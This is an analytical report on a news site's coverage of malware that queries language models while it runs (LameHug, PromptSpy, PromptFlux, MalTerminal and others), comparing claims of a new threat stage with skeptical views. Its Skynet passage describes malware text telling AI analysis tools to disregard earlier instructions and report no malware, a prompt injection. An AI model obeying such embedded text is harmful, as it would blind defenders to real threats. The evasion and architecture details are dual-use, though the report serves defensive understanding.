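# Ravie Lakshmanan's reporting on malware that calls or embeds large language models

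## The articles and the kind of malware they describe

Malware is software written to act against a computer's owner, for instance by stealing documents or locking files for ransom. Nearly all of it runs code that its author wrote in advance. In July 2025, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team described a program that instead got commands from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text or computer code in answer to written instructions. The program sent the model a written request and ran the commands it returned. By February 2026, researchers had disclosed at least four more programs that query a model while they run. Such programs are called LLM-enabled malware.

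The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site unconnected with Y Combinator's discussion forum Hacker News, covered all five. According to its *About* page, the site is independent and has 50 million readers a year, including security chiefs, IT executives and heads of government agencies. Ravie Lakshmanan reports for the site on cybersecurity and privacy. Lakshmanan has a dual master's degree in journalism and computer science from Columbia University, has worked as a software programmer, and has also written for the technology site The Next Web.

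Lakshmanan has the byline on an 18 September 2026 article about a data stealer called PhantomRaven. His authorship of the five articles on LLM-enabled malware is unconfirmed. The site's news feed lists The Hacker News as their author, so this report credits them to the site.

### Five articles in seven months

The series began with The Hacker News' *CERT-UA Discovers LAMEHUG Malware Linked to APT28, Using LLM for Phishing Campaign* (2025). CERT-UA is Ukraine's computer emergency response team, and APT28 is a hacking group that works for the Russian state. *Someone Created First AI-Powered Ransomware Using OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b Model* (2025) followed in August and describes PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for unlocking them. *Researchers Uncover GPT-4-Powered MalTerminal Malware Creating Ransomware, Reverse Shell* (2025) appeared in September.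 A reverse shell is a connection that an infected computer opens to the attacker, who can then run commands on the computer. *Google Uncovers PROMPTFLUX Malware That Uses Gemini AI to Rewrite Its Code* (2025) followed in November, and *PromptSpy Android Malware Abuses Gemini AI to Automate Recent-Apps Persistence* (2026) in February. Persistence is malware's ability to stay on a device when the owner tries to close it or restarts the machine.

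| Date of article | Malware | Who made the discovery | Model it queries | What it requests from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | LameHug | CERT-UA | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct (Alibaba Cloud) | Commands that collect system information and documents |
| 27 August 2025 | PromptLock | ESET, a Slovak security company | gpt-oss:20b (OpenAI) | Scripts that search, copy out and encrypt files |
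| 20 September 2025 | MalTerminal | SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Code for ransomware or a reverse shell |
| 5 November 2025 | PromptFlux | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Gemini 1.5 Flash or later (Google) | A disguised rewrite of the program's own code |
| 19 February 2026 | PromptSpy | ESET | Gemini (Google) | Directions for tapping the screen so that the app stays open |

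LameHug and PromptLock use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, outside the developer's control. MalTerminal, PromptFlux and PromptSpy depend on models that OpenAI and Google keep on their own servers, and either company can cut off a customer it catches misusing them. LameHug, however, reached its model, Qwen, through Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and could have cut off its access. PromptLock needs no such company, because, as ESET explained to The Hacker News, an attacker can connect the victim's network to a server that runs the model.

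More than five such programs have been reported. ThaiCERT's *Google Reports Hackers Using Gemini to Develop Malware and Conduct End-to-End Cyberattacks* (2026) relays Google's account of HonestCue, which obtains code from Gemini and runs it in the computer's memory. Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, an analysis for the security company Cisco Talos, described a later Windows program called CLOSEDQUORUM with autonomous command and control. Command and control, or C2, is the channel through which an attacker sends orders to malware and receives its results. In CLOSEDQUORUM, language models choose these orders in place of the attacker. The program consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before its next action, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026).

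### What makes malware LLM-enabled

The program contains a prompt, the written instruction for the model, and in most of these cases the malware's author fixed its wording in the code. The program sends the prompt through an API, the interface by which software queries an online service, and includes an access token or key if the service requires one. The model returns a list of commands, a script or, in PromptSpy's case, a spot on the screen to tap, and the program acts on the response.

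So the harmful part need not exist until the program runs. This matters because much detection relies on recognizing indicators of compromise, which are traces of a known attack, such as a file fingerprint or a network address. Defenders share these indicators, and security software looks for them. ESET pointed out in the PromptLock article that the indicators may vary between runs when a model writes new scripts each time.

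However, the call to the model is itself a fairly conspicuous trace. Google's researchers found PromptFlux by searching VirusTotal for any code that contacted Gemini, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025). (VirusTotal is a Google-owned service where anyone can upload files to be scanned for malware.) *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026), a research paper on defences, says that cloud-hosted models have created a "new operational dependency for adversaries"; malware that relies on a remote model may not get a response.

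PhantomRaven was likely written with an LLM's help, according to the security company CrowdStrike, but it doesn't use one when it runs. Lakshmanan reported CrowdStrike's analysis in The Hacker News' *Claimed Bug Bounty Hunter Likely Used LLM to Build PhantomRaven npm Stealer* (2026). The malware's operator uploaded more than 100 malicious packages to npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Once a programmer installs one, the malware collects email addresses, details of the machine, and settings from the systems that build and release the programmer's software, and sends all this to the attacker's server. Since it does this without a model, closing the author's LLM account would not affect copies already installed.

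CrowdStrike may well be right, but its evidence is indirect. The company has high confidence that a model wrote the code because of wordy comments, leftover placeholder passages and statistical patterns in the text. An analyst who opens LameHug can read the prompt and see where the program sends it. With PhantomRaven the analyst has to judge from style. (The operator's purpose is odd, too. He claims to be a bug bounty hunter, someone whom companies reward for reporting security flaws, and to have collected from at least nine organisations. CrowdStrike has not seen his stolen data for sale on criminal markets.)

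Skynet falls outside the definition for another reason, which is that it never queries a model. The Hacker News described it towards the end of the LameHug article, drawing on research by the security company Check Point. The program tries to detect whether it is running in a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing suspicious files, then gathers information about the computer and sets up a connection through the Tor anonymity network. Its code also contains plain text telling any AI tool a defender might use to examine the file to disregard its earlier instructions and report that it found no malware. Hiding instructions in material that a model will read is called prompt injection, and in this case it did not work.

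News coverage does not always distinguish between these kinds of malware. The Hacker News (2025) article on PromptFlux repeats a list from Google of what it describes as "LLM-powered malware". The list includes LameHug and PromptLock, but also FruitShell, which resembles Skynet in at least one respect, since its prompts are meant to get past AI security systems. The entry for QuietVault says that it steals programmers' credentials and doesn't mention a model. A count of cases based on lists like this will therefore combine different kinds of malware.

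### How such an article comes about

The LameHug article is a good example. CERT-UA published its advisory, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), on 17 July 2025, and The Hacker News published its article the next day. The article opens with the agency's disclosure and quotes the advisory twice. It also reports that CERT-UA attributed the attack to APT28 with "medium confidence". The basis for that confidence level remains unclear; the law firm Mishcon de Reya remarked in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) that CERT-UA had given no rationale.

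After the main finding, the article covers related news, in this case another APT28 tool and Skynet, and quotes whoever investigated each. A few sentences between the quotations are the reporter's own, including one that describes the use of Hugging Face as "yet another reminder of how threat actors are weaponizing legitimate services". On 25 July, the site added an update with a second analysis, by the network security company Cato Networks, which considered the campaign more a test of new capabilities than a full operation.

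The other articles add a small amount of original reporting, though nearly all the technical findings come from the disclosing company or agency. Google shared its PromptFlux report with The Hacker News, whose article also included an objection from the security researcher Marcus Hutchins. For PromptSpy, the site asked Google for comment and added the reply after publication. ESET told the site when and from which country someone had uploaded PromptLock to VirusTotal, and an update of 3 September revised the article's account of what that program was. The site has a steady supply of material. Its *Contact Us* page invites press releases and expert commentary, and lists Lakshmanan's address among those for news tips. Many of the companies that disclose such findings also sell protection against malware, which is a reason to be cautious about how they describe a threat, though not to disbelieve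 their analysis of a file.

Any outlook behind these articles has to be inferred from what Lakshmanan selects, how he words the linking sentences and what he later amends, because none of them is an opinion column or argues a thesis about LLM-enabled malware. The linking sentences tend to present individual cases as signs of a wider trend. He calls PromptLock "another sign that AI has made it easier for cybercriminals" to launch campaigns. He describes Skynet's failed trick as rudimentary, yet writes in the same sentence that it "heralds a new wave of cyber attacks". In his signed article on PhantomRaven, he writes that the case "once again highlights how threat actors are increasingly adopting the technology" and so saving time and effort. That may be true, but he doesn't measure how much time or effort this operator saved.

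Other editorial choices offset this lean. The PromptSpy article opens by attributing its main claim to ESET, whose researchers discovered "what they say is" the first Android malware of its type. The site gave Hutchins two paragraphs for his objection. It also tells readers what it has added to an article after publication, and it dates the updates to the LameHug and PromptLock articles. The headlines are less careful. The one on PromptLock, for example, uses "First AI-Powered Ransomware" without a hedge.

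It is hard to know how much of this to credit to Lakshmanan. Phrases like "another sign" are standard in trade news, and an editor may have written the headlines. His byline is confirmed on only one of the six articles, so it is safer to attribute the outlook to the site.

### Two disputes among readers

People who follow this news disagree about whether the technique is significantly new. SentinelOne's researchers call it "a qualitative shift in adversary tradecraft", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant*. Google wrote of "a new operational phase of AI abuse", a phrase that NYU's Tandon engineering school repeated in *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. Hutchins thinks companies are inflating the importance of what he calls "AI slop malware".

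Sources disagree about which program came first. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, describes LameHug as the first known malware to build AI directly into its attack. SentinelOne says MalTerminal was first. SC Media's *Novel malware taps GPT4 for ransomware creation* reports that MalTerminal contacts an OpenAI address whose use suggests a date before November 2023. Both claims can probably be true, since MalTerminal appears to be older but LameHug became public first, in a campaign against real targets. Being first in either sense does not show that a program does anything ordinary malware could not.

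The other dispute is about harm. A proof of concept is a program built to show that something can be done, not for use against victims. Malware is "in the wild" when someone has used it against real targets. A file on VirusTotal could be either, because criminals, researchers and students all upload files there. Better evidence comes from victims who report attacks, or from telemetry, the reports that security software sends back from customers' devices. Telemetry shows whether a malicious file has reached a device, but the file may have achieved nothing there.

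The evidence that this malware has been used in real attacks varies widely. *FragBench* (2026), a research paper on attacks that people split into harmless-looking pieces, grades the evidence in published incident reports that mention LLMs. It gives LameHug, also called PromptSteal, the top grade, "directly observed", as a live attack. Attackers emailed LameHug to Ukrainian government offices, though The Hacker News noted that nobody yet knew how successful the approach had been. PromptFlux gets no grade, with a note that the sample was still under development. TechRadar reported that SentinelOne had found no evidence of anyone deploying MalTerminal. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) cautioned that nobody had confirmed the use of CLOSEDQUORUM in the wild.

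## The view that a new stage of malware has begun: LameHug and PromptSpy

People who think a new stage of malware has begun argue that malware that queries a model is harder to detect, because its file contains less harmful code for a scanner to find and its traces can vary between runs. They also argue that it can adapt. An ordinary program taps the wrong place if a phone's menus differ from those its author expected, but a model can fit its response to the device if the program sends it information about the device.

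The security company Trend Micro holds this view. Its *Annual APT Report 2025* dates the "first practical deployment" of LLMs in active malware to 2025 and gives LameHug as its example. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls such programs "a significant step toward more autonomous and adaptive malware", though it also describes them as nascent. LameHug and PromptSpy are the best cases for testing the view because they come closest to real operations among the five programs that The Hacker News covered.

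### How LameHug worked

On 10 July 2025, CERT-UA received reports of suspicious emails to Ukrainian government bodies. The sender had taken over an email account and posed as an official of the relevant ministry, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) from SSSCIP, the state communications service to which CERT-UA belongs. The emails carried a ZIP archive named to look like a PDF, which held a Windows program written in Python. In *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, Simonovich (2025), who analysed the samples for Cato Networks, found that the program showed a harmless document to anyone who opened it.

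Meanwhile, LameHug sent two requests through Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model. One was for Windows commands to record the computer's hardware, running programs, network settings and user accounts. The other was for commands to copy office documents, PDFs and text files from the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders. LameHug ran whatever commands the model returned, gathered the results in one folder and uploaded them to a server the attackers controlled.

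Some copies posed as AI image generators instead. They did contact a real image model, and the same theft went on in the background.

CERT-UA had medium confidence that APT28 was the attacker. Google later named APT28 without that qualifier, and said it had discovered the malware in June, before CERT-UA received the reports. This adds some support for the attribution, but Google didn't explain its reasoning in its account of the program either.

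### What a fixed prompt leaves unchanged

Both requests are in LameHug's code, disguised only with base64, a standard way of writing data as ordinary characters that anyone can reverse. So the tasks are the same on every computer, and only the commands the model returns can vary. The model might choose a different Windows tool for the same job or order the steps differently. Security software that searches for the exact commands from an earlier attack could then miss the new ones.

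This advantage is real but narrow. Every copy of the same file still has the same fingerprint. The encoded requests, the connection to Hugging Face, the folder for the stolen material and the address of the receiving server also stay the same until the author releases a new version. The program's general behavior stays the same too. It arrives in an email attachment, takes an inventory of the computer, copies documents from three folders and uploads them. Software that watches for this pattern can detect it whether a person or a language model wrote the commands.

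Gianpaolo Russo, who works on AI and cyber operations at the research organization MITRE, made a stronger claim in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE: Russian APT28's LameHug, a Pilot for Future AI Cyber-Attacks*. He said that someone scanning LameHug's files would find no malicious payload and no code for sending data out. The second part seems to be wrong, since Simonovich found the upload code and the server's details in the scripts. The files do lack the commands for collecting information. CERT-UA recorded one set of these commands, which is a chain of standard Windows tools. LameHug's author could have run the request once, pasted the response into the program and left the model out.

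LameHug supports the claim about adaptation even less. Neither of its requests to the model contains any information about the victim's computer, so the model has nothing to adapt to, although the security company Logpoint (2025) announced that the malware "adapts in real time" and prompts a model to assess the victim's network. The program also doesn't send the results back for a second attempt. Google's researchers wrote that it "blindly executed" the model's output, so a faulty command would simply fail. iTnews pointed out in *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* that Google did not confirm that the commands work reliably. Russo saw no "intelligent control" in LameHug. People had scripted the attack, and the model only filled in low-level steps.

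### The 270 tokens

Cato's analysis found that the attackers behind LameHug had used about 270 Hugging Face tokens. These are access tokens, the credentials that let a program into an online service, not the small pieces of text that "token" usually means in writing about AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the attackers had probably stolen them.

A supply that large suggests that the attackers expected to lose some. If Hugging Face cancels one token, the attackers can use the others, so the company would have to find and cancel them all. An analyst with a copy of the malware could help by extracting whichever tokens it contains. Once none of them work, LameHug receives no commands and can do almost nothing, whereas a conventional program with the same commands in its code would keep collecting documents.

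The attackers could get around canceled tokens by running Qwen, which is open-weight, on their own server. They would then have to distribute a new version of LameHug, and its requests would go to an unfamiliar address. They would also lose one benefit of using Hugging Face, since The Hacker News pointed out in July that malicious traffic to the service blends in because many businesses use it. Canceling tokens also doesn't help victims whose documents have already been stolen, and LameHug needs the model only briefly.

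### A test or an operation?

On 25 July, The Hacker News added to its article Cato's view that LameHug was a test. Simonovich gave five reasons for this view. The code was basic and lacked the evasion techniques that APT28 normally uses. Its developers hadn't tried to hide the use of an AI service. The prompts were easy to identify. Several variants sent out the stolen files in different ways, which looked like experimentation. Russian hackers also have a history of testing their tools in Ukraine.

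The simplicity of the code is the best of these reasons. The same article in The Hacker News describes Authentic Antics, an APT28 tool for stealing access to Microsoft email accounts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that "significant thought" had gone into making it blend in with normal Outlook activity. A group capable of such work probably didn't regard LameHug as a finished product. However, this argument only works if APT28 was behind LameHug, and CERT-UA was only moderately sure of that. If a less skilled group wrote it, the simple code may reflect the limits of their ability more than their purpose.

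The other reasons are weaker. Criminals and spies often release several variants of malware that they use in real attacks. As for the location, Russia is at war with Ukraine and has good reason to want Ukrainian officials' documents, whether or not it is also testing something.

In November 2025, Google classified LameHug, which it calls PromptSteal, as "observed in operations", and PromptFlux and PromptLock as "experimental". It said PromptSteal was the first malware it had seen query an LLM in live operations, and that newer samples hid their code better and used a different C2 method. So someone had thought LameHug worth improving, and at least one of Cato's reasons no longer applied to the latest version.

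Still, Cato and Google could both be right. A test on real officials is also a live operation, and Google's label shows that attackers used the program but not that they gained anything from it. The Hacker News said in July that it was unknown whether the method had worked, and neither Cato nor Google supplied evidence that would settle that question.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covered two more programs, CanFail and LongStream, from suspected Russian attacks on Ukrainian organizations. Their developers had used a model beforehand to add harmless filler that hides the code's purpose. LongStream, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. Google doesn't describe either program as querying a model while it runs. This suggests, though only weakly because these attackers may have no connection with APT28, that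 LameHug's method didn't quickly become standard.

Cato and Russo don't reject the idea of a new stage. Simonovich wrote that LameHug "signals the beginning of a new era". Russo called the program "fairly primitive" and said his team had built a nearly identical prototype, but he expected later attacks to let models make more decisions. On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in another *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that attackers increasingly deploy autonomous systems of several AI agents. That fits Russo's forecast, although an attacker who directs AI agents isn't necessarily using malware that contains a prompt.

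### PromptSpy and the argument from adaptability

PromptSpy gives the model information about the victim's device, acts on the response, and then reports what happened. Logpoint wrongly attributed this behavior to LameHug.

According to ESET's report, the attack begins with a fake banking app that imitates JPMorgan Chase. The app offers PromptSpy as an "update", which the user has to install by hand. PromptSpy then requests access to Android's accessibility services, which exist to help people with disabilities and allow an app to read the screen and press buttons. If the user agrees, a loading message appears. Behind it, PromptSpy opens the list of recently used apps and sends Gemini a text description of the screen, with the wording, type and position of every item.

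Gemini returns one action, such as a long press, and where on the screen to perform it. PromptSpy performs the action and sends Gemini a description of the new screen, along with the earlier exchange. This continues until Gemini confirms that the app is locked in the list, so that the user can't easily swipe it away.

PromptSpy uses a model because manufacturers put the lock in different places, so malware that taps fixed positions will work on only some phones. Lukáš Štefanko, an ESET researcher quoted by The Hacker News, says that Gemini lets attackers adapt to "more or less any device, layout, or OS version", which could give them many more potential victims.

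This is a good argument, and much better than any argument based on LameHug. PromptSpy's instructions are also fixed, but the description of the screen differs on each phone, and the model can correct a step that didn't work. It would be hard to get the same result by reusing an old response. ESET's report gives an example exchange but no figures on how often the method succeeds or on how many kinds of phone it works. The report's phrase "virtually any device" is a prediction based on the design.

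### How much of PromptSpy needs Gemini

PromptSpy uses Gemini to stay open, but the harm comes from a separate remote-access module. The module is based on VNC, a common system for viewing and controlling another device's screen. It lets the attacker watch the phone live, tap and type on it, and capture its unlock PIN. PromptSpy also places invisible shapes over buttons such as "Uninstall" to block the owner's taps. ESET describes no role for Gemini in the remote access or the blocking of taps.

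In January 2026, someone in Hong Kong uploaded to VirusTotal three samples of an earlier version of PromptSpy, which ESET named VNCSpy. VNCSpy already had the remote-access module. PromptSpy, a more advanced program built on it, appeared on VirusTotal in February, and ESET says it added the use of Gemini to keep the app open. Without Gemini, an attacker could still control the phone, but the owner would find it easier to close the app and break the connection.

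ESET acknowledged that generative AI is used in "a relatively minor part" of PromptSpy's code. Computer Weekly included that qualification. The Hacker News left it out but reported that the program's main purpose was remote access.

Cutting off access to the model would also disrupt PromptSpy less than it would LameHug. PromptSpy gets its Gemini key from the attackers' server, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found in May 2026 that the attackers can replace the key without reinstalling the app. Google disabled the accounts and other assets it had linked to the attackers, but they could open a new account and send out a new key if they still had a working server.

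In the same analysis, Google's researchers make the most ambitious claim about PromptSpy, that its author probably designed it to carry out other tasks on the phone besides locking an app. ESET had said that the prompt was fixed, but Google found that only the general instructions were fixed and that a separate part of the code added the goal. The inference is reasonable, since a programmer who only wanted to lock one app would have little reason to separate the two. But locking the app is the only goal that either company has described. Google nonetheless presents PromptSpy as a primary example of malware that acts without human supervision, which is hard to reconcile with a module meant to let a person operate the phone.

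### The caveat missing from the article

ESET said twice that it had not seen PromptSpy in its telemetry, and it called the program "a possible proof of concept". The Hacker News article omits this caveat. It refers to a campaign that targets users in Argentina, and it quotes Google as saying it had no evidence of PromptSpy in the Google Play store. A reader could easily conclude that the malware had infected people's devices.

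ESET had reason to suspect a real campaign, and used the word "campaign" itself. The four PromptSpy samples came from Argentina. There had been a website for distributing them, which was offline by the time ESET looked, and a fake bank page in Spanish. ESET also found a second malicious app, signed with the same developer certificate, that may have been meant to lead victims to PromptSpy. Lakshmanan's article reported the evidence for a campaign but left out the main reason for doubt, which was that PromptSpy had not appeared in ESET's telemetry. That absence doesn't prove that nobody was infected, because the telemetry covers only devices with ESET's software.

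### RatHat, a later relative

A similar technique has since appeared in malware with a clearer commercial purpose. RatHat, which the security company Zimperium analyzed, steals from Android users' bank accounts. Arntz (2026) reports in *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* that RatHat sends a description of the screen to a live AI assistant, which determines where to tap or scroll. Arntz adds that because the sequence of actions varies, RatHat is harder to catch with security tools that rely on signatures and rules. This argument about varying traces is more convincing for RatHat than for LameHug, because RatHat's behavior on the phone can change as well as the wording of its commands.

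RatHat's operators control infected phones from a web console. The Hacker News' *RatHat Android Malware Console Uses Gemini to Identify Higher-Value Victims* (2026) reports that the security company Cleafy has traced nearly 100 deployments of this console since April 2026. Cleafy thinks this fits a paid service in which each criminal customer runs a separate copy. If so, RatHat is better evidence of a new stage than PromptSpy, which may never have had a user besides its author. But the number of consoles doesn't show how many phones they control. The console uses Gemini to estimate victims' bank balances, but this happens on the criminals' side, after the malware has collected the data. RatHat gets passwords from fake login screens and PINs by recording where the owner touches the screen, and neither method requires a language model.

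## The view that the novelty is overstated: PromptFlux and MalTerminal

Skeptics accept that malware can query a language model, but they doubt that the model gives attackers much they lacked before. They also think security companies have presented unfinished or experimental code as a turning point. PromptFlux and MalTerminal are the best examples for this argument, because Google reported no victims of PromptFlux and SentinelOne reported none of MalTerminal.

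### A script meant to rewrite itself

Google Threat Intelligence Group found PromptFlux in early June 2025 and described it publicly that November. PromptFlux is a dropper, a program that installs other software, written in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language. It opens a decoy installer to hide its other activity and tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders.

The unusual part is a module named "Thinking Robot". It uses an API key in its code to prompt Gemini for VBScript that will get past antivirus software. The author intended PromptFlux to save a disguised version of itself in the Windows Startup folder, whose contents run whenever the user logs in. In another variant, a different function prompts Gemini every hour to rewrite the whole program. Each rewrite has to keep the decoy, the API key and the rewriting function so that it can produce the next.

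PromptFlux was unfinished, according to the same report. Its author had "commented out" the self-modification function, marking its lines so that the computer ignores them. Other features were incomplete, and the program limited its own calls to Gemini. It had no demonstrated ability to compromise a network or device. Google concluded that PromptFlux was in development or testing and disabled the assets connected with it. Google did not say whether the hourly function was switched on, or whether any rewritten version had ever run.

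### Hutchins's objections

In a LinkedIn post that The Hacker News quoted, Marcus Hutchins objected that the prompt assumes Gemini "just instinctively knows how to evade antiviruses (it doesn't)". Google's account suggests that PromptFlux gives the model little useful information. Google mentions no data sent to Gemini about which antivirus product is on the computer or whether a scanner caught the previous version.

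But a model may not need that knowledge to defeat the simplest scanners, which look for known patterns in a file. The research paper *Vibe Coded Malware* describes using AI coding tools to write differently structured versions of the same malicious scripts, of a kind that attackers use against routers and cameras. Rules written in YARA, a common language for describing suspicious files, failed to generalize across the versions, but monitoring the scripts' behavior remained reliable. Hutchins is therefore probably right if by "antiviruses" he means modern security software, but too dismissive if he means pattern matching.

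He also pointed out that PromptFlux has no "entropy", or source of randomness, to make each version different, and nothing to ensure that a new version works. The lack of entropy matters less, because language models usually vary their answers to a repeated request, but the lack of a check is a serious flaw. In tests for Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered*, researchers persuaded GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to write malicious code, but it didn't work effectively. Newer models write much better code, but one bad rewrite could still end the chain, since each version has to produce the next. Google wrote that the hourly prompt ensures that the new variant "remains viable", but telling a model to preserve a function doesn't test whether it did.

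Hutchins's last objection was that the self-modification function was not in use. Google had already acknowledged this, but argued that the function's presence, together with an active log of Gemini's responses, "clearly indicates the author's goal of creating a metamorphic script", one that changes its own code from one generation to the next.

That is a fair conclusion about intent. It also fits Axios's report that the author kept uploading new versions to VirusTotal, probably to see whether scanners would detect them. But Hutchins was writing about whether the program works, and the author's intent doesn't show that it does. Judging by Google's description, the version with the disabled function could request new code and record the response, but couldn't replace itself.

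Google's summary of its findings blurs this difference. It names PromptFlux as an example of tools that "obfuscate their own code to evade detection" but does not mention that the function was off. PromptFlux supports a more modest claim that John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, made in an interview. O'Flaherty (2025), in *AI Autopsy*, quotes him as saying that most of this malware is experimental but "a step forward from hypothetical".

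### Would it matter if it worked?

Hutchins has since made a broader argument that doesn't depend on the bugs in PromptFlux. In an interview reported in *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026), he explained that criminals have used self-rewriting code for decades and can buy good tools for it on underground markets. The security industry responded by monitoring what programs do instead of checking how their code looks. He sees no reason for attackers to adopt "a worse version of an existing technology just because it uses AI".

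This is convincing as far as disguise goes, although some computers still lack behavioral protection. It doesn't cover PromptSpy, which used a model to find its way around unfamiliar phone screens. Self-rewriting code can't do that. Hutchins also tested what unskilled people can get from a model and found that the malware usually didn't work, but Scholes doesn't name the models he tried, and results like these date quickly. (Hutchins now works for Expel, a security company, so he isn't outside the industry he criticizes.)

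Figures from the security company Palo Alto Networks seem to support him. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), the company's Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, including some that merely had "ChatGPT" in the file name. Only 12 had appeared on customers' devices, and the company's products blocked all of them without any new method of detection. However, the report doesn't describe any of the 12 as querying a model while running. The device records also end in June 2025, before CERT-UA disclosed LameHug, so they can't show how well security software handles later programs.

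### The article compared with Google's report

The full headline in The Hacker News states that PromptFlux "Uses Gemini AI to Rewrite Its Code Hourly". Someone who read only the headline would think that a finished program was already changing itself every hour. The body of the article is more accurate, because it attributes the hourly rewriting to one version, calls the malware experimental, and reports that the function was disabled and that the malware had no means to compromise a device.

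On the same day, Ars Technica's headline on Google's findings, *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025), erred in the opposite direction. Google had listed three of the five, including LameHug, as "observed in operations", and its report gives no basis for saying that all five fail.

The Hacker News evidently added Hutchins's objection after publication, since a text of the article dated 5 November 2025 lacks it. The addition improved the article, which had otherwise relied on Google for its assessment of PromptFlux. But the site attached no update notice, although it had done so in its LameHug and PromptLock coverage, so later readers can't tell that early readers got only Google's side.

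Most of the article follows Google's report closely. But the article wrongly calls the hacking group APT41 Iranian, whereas Google Threat Intelligence Group describes it as backed by China. The next two groups on the article's list are Iranian, which may explain the mistake.

Two omissions matter more for understanding the malware. The article doesn't mention that Google had disabled the assets behind PromptFlux. Its entry on QuietVault also doesn't mention that the program uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more passwords and keys, which is the reason for including it.

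### MalTerminal

The site handled MalTerminal more cautiously. The Hacker News (2025) attributed the claim that it was the earliest known example to the researchers.

MalTerminal's operator has to choose between ransomware and a reverse shell before the program gets the code from GPT-4. Waiting for this choice makes it poorly suited to infecting strangers' computers unnoticed. It more closely resembles a code generator that an attacker or a researcher would run on a machine they already controlled.

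SentinelLABS also found a companion tool called FalconShield, which uses a GPT model to judge whether a Python file is malicious and to write an analysis report. That sounds more like a defender's project than a criminal's. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* concludes from this that MalTerminal was "almost certainly non-hostile experimentation". The conclusion is plausible, but "almost certainly" seems too strong, since criminals also want to know whether their code looks malicious. The Hacker News said only that MalTerminal might be a proof of concept or a red team tool, which is used in authorized attacks to test an organization's defenses.

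The claim about MalTerminal's age rests on an address in its code that OpenAI retired in early November 2023. The inference is sensible but not conclusive, because someone could have copied the address from an old example after that.

### How keys and prompts give malware away

SentinelLABS found MalTerminal by searching for the API keys and prompts that malware authors often leave in their files. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, describes two methods. The first uses YARA rules to find the distinctive format of each provider's keys. OpenAI's keys, for instance, contain an identifier in base64. The second searches for text structured like a prompt, then uses a small language model to classify whether the prompt's purpose is malicious.

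The search for keys covered a year of VirusTotal files and found more than 7,000 samples with over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by accident, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The prompts were therefore important for narrowing the search. They also help with analysis, because a prompt may state in plain English what the malware is for, which an analyst normally has to work out from the code.

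Even the version of PromptFlux that rewrote itself hourly had to keep its key each time, though the model might disguise how the key appeared in the file. David Sancho, a researcher at Trend Micro, told O'Flaherty that new PromptFlux infections were already ineffective because Google had disabled the keys.

More careful developers can keep the key out of the file, as PromptSpy's developer did, but others still leave it in. The security company Arctic Wolf examined a set of malware samples and found that roughly 8% had code for calling a model while running and about 7% contained a fixed key. If those are mostly the same samples, few developers have stopped putting the key in the file.

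### Too many firsts

Any claim that a program is the first of its kind is provisional, because VirusTotal keeps old files and a new search can always find an earlier program, as happened with MalTerminal.

More than six weeks after The Hacker News covered MalTerminal, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced the "First Use of 'Just-in-Time' AI in Malware" in a heading. The sentence below it states only that Google's own researchers had identified such malware for the first time, a narrower claim that may well be true but is much less interesting.

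Recorded Future counted four "first-ever" announcements between July and November 2025. They were about MalTerminal, LameHug, PromptLock and an espionage campaign in which, according to the AI company Anthropic, Chinese state hackers used its coding tool Claude Code. The claims don't all conflict, because one is about which malware is oldest, another about use by a state and another about ransomware. ESET later announced the first Android malware of this type. Almost any new program can be called the first of something if the claim has enough qualifiers, and headlines rarely include them.

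### HonestCue and Google's view in February 2026

HonestCue avoids one of the main weaknesses of PromptFlux. Google Threat Intelligence Group found samples in September 2025 and described them in February 2026. HonestCue sends Gemini a fixed request for a short C# program that downloads and runs another piece of malware. It then compiles the response with a standard Microsoft component and runs it in memory. Google wrote that this leaves no trace of the payload on the disk, although one of the prompts Google published asks for code that saves the download as a temporary file.

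Fulfilling this request requires no knowledge of antivirus software. Ordinary installers also download and run files, and Google acknowledged that the prompt isn't malicious in itself, so Gemini has little reason to refuse. Google trained Gemini to reject requests like those in PromptFlux, but that training would be less useful here. Hutchins's broader argument still applies, because the author could have written the code into the program in advance, as with LameHug.

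HonestCue also seems to have been unfinished. One of its prompts is for a program that only displays a greeting, which looks like a test. A single VirusTotal user had submitted many slightly different samples. Google Threat Intelligence Group inferred that the developer was one person or a small group with modest skills, probably still at the proof-of-concept stage.

Google's November 2025 report, which had provoked Hutchins, described a new operational phase, but the company's statements in February 2026 were close to what the skeptics had been saying. Google said it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". It added that experimental AI-enabled malware had not caused any "revolutionary paradigm shifts", though it expected more such testing.

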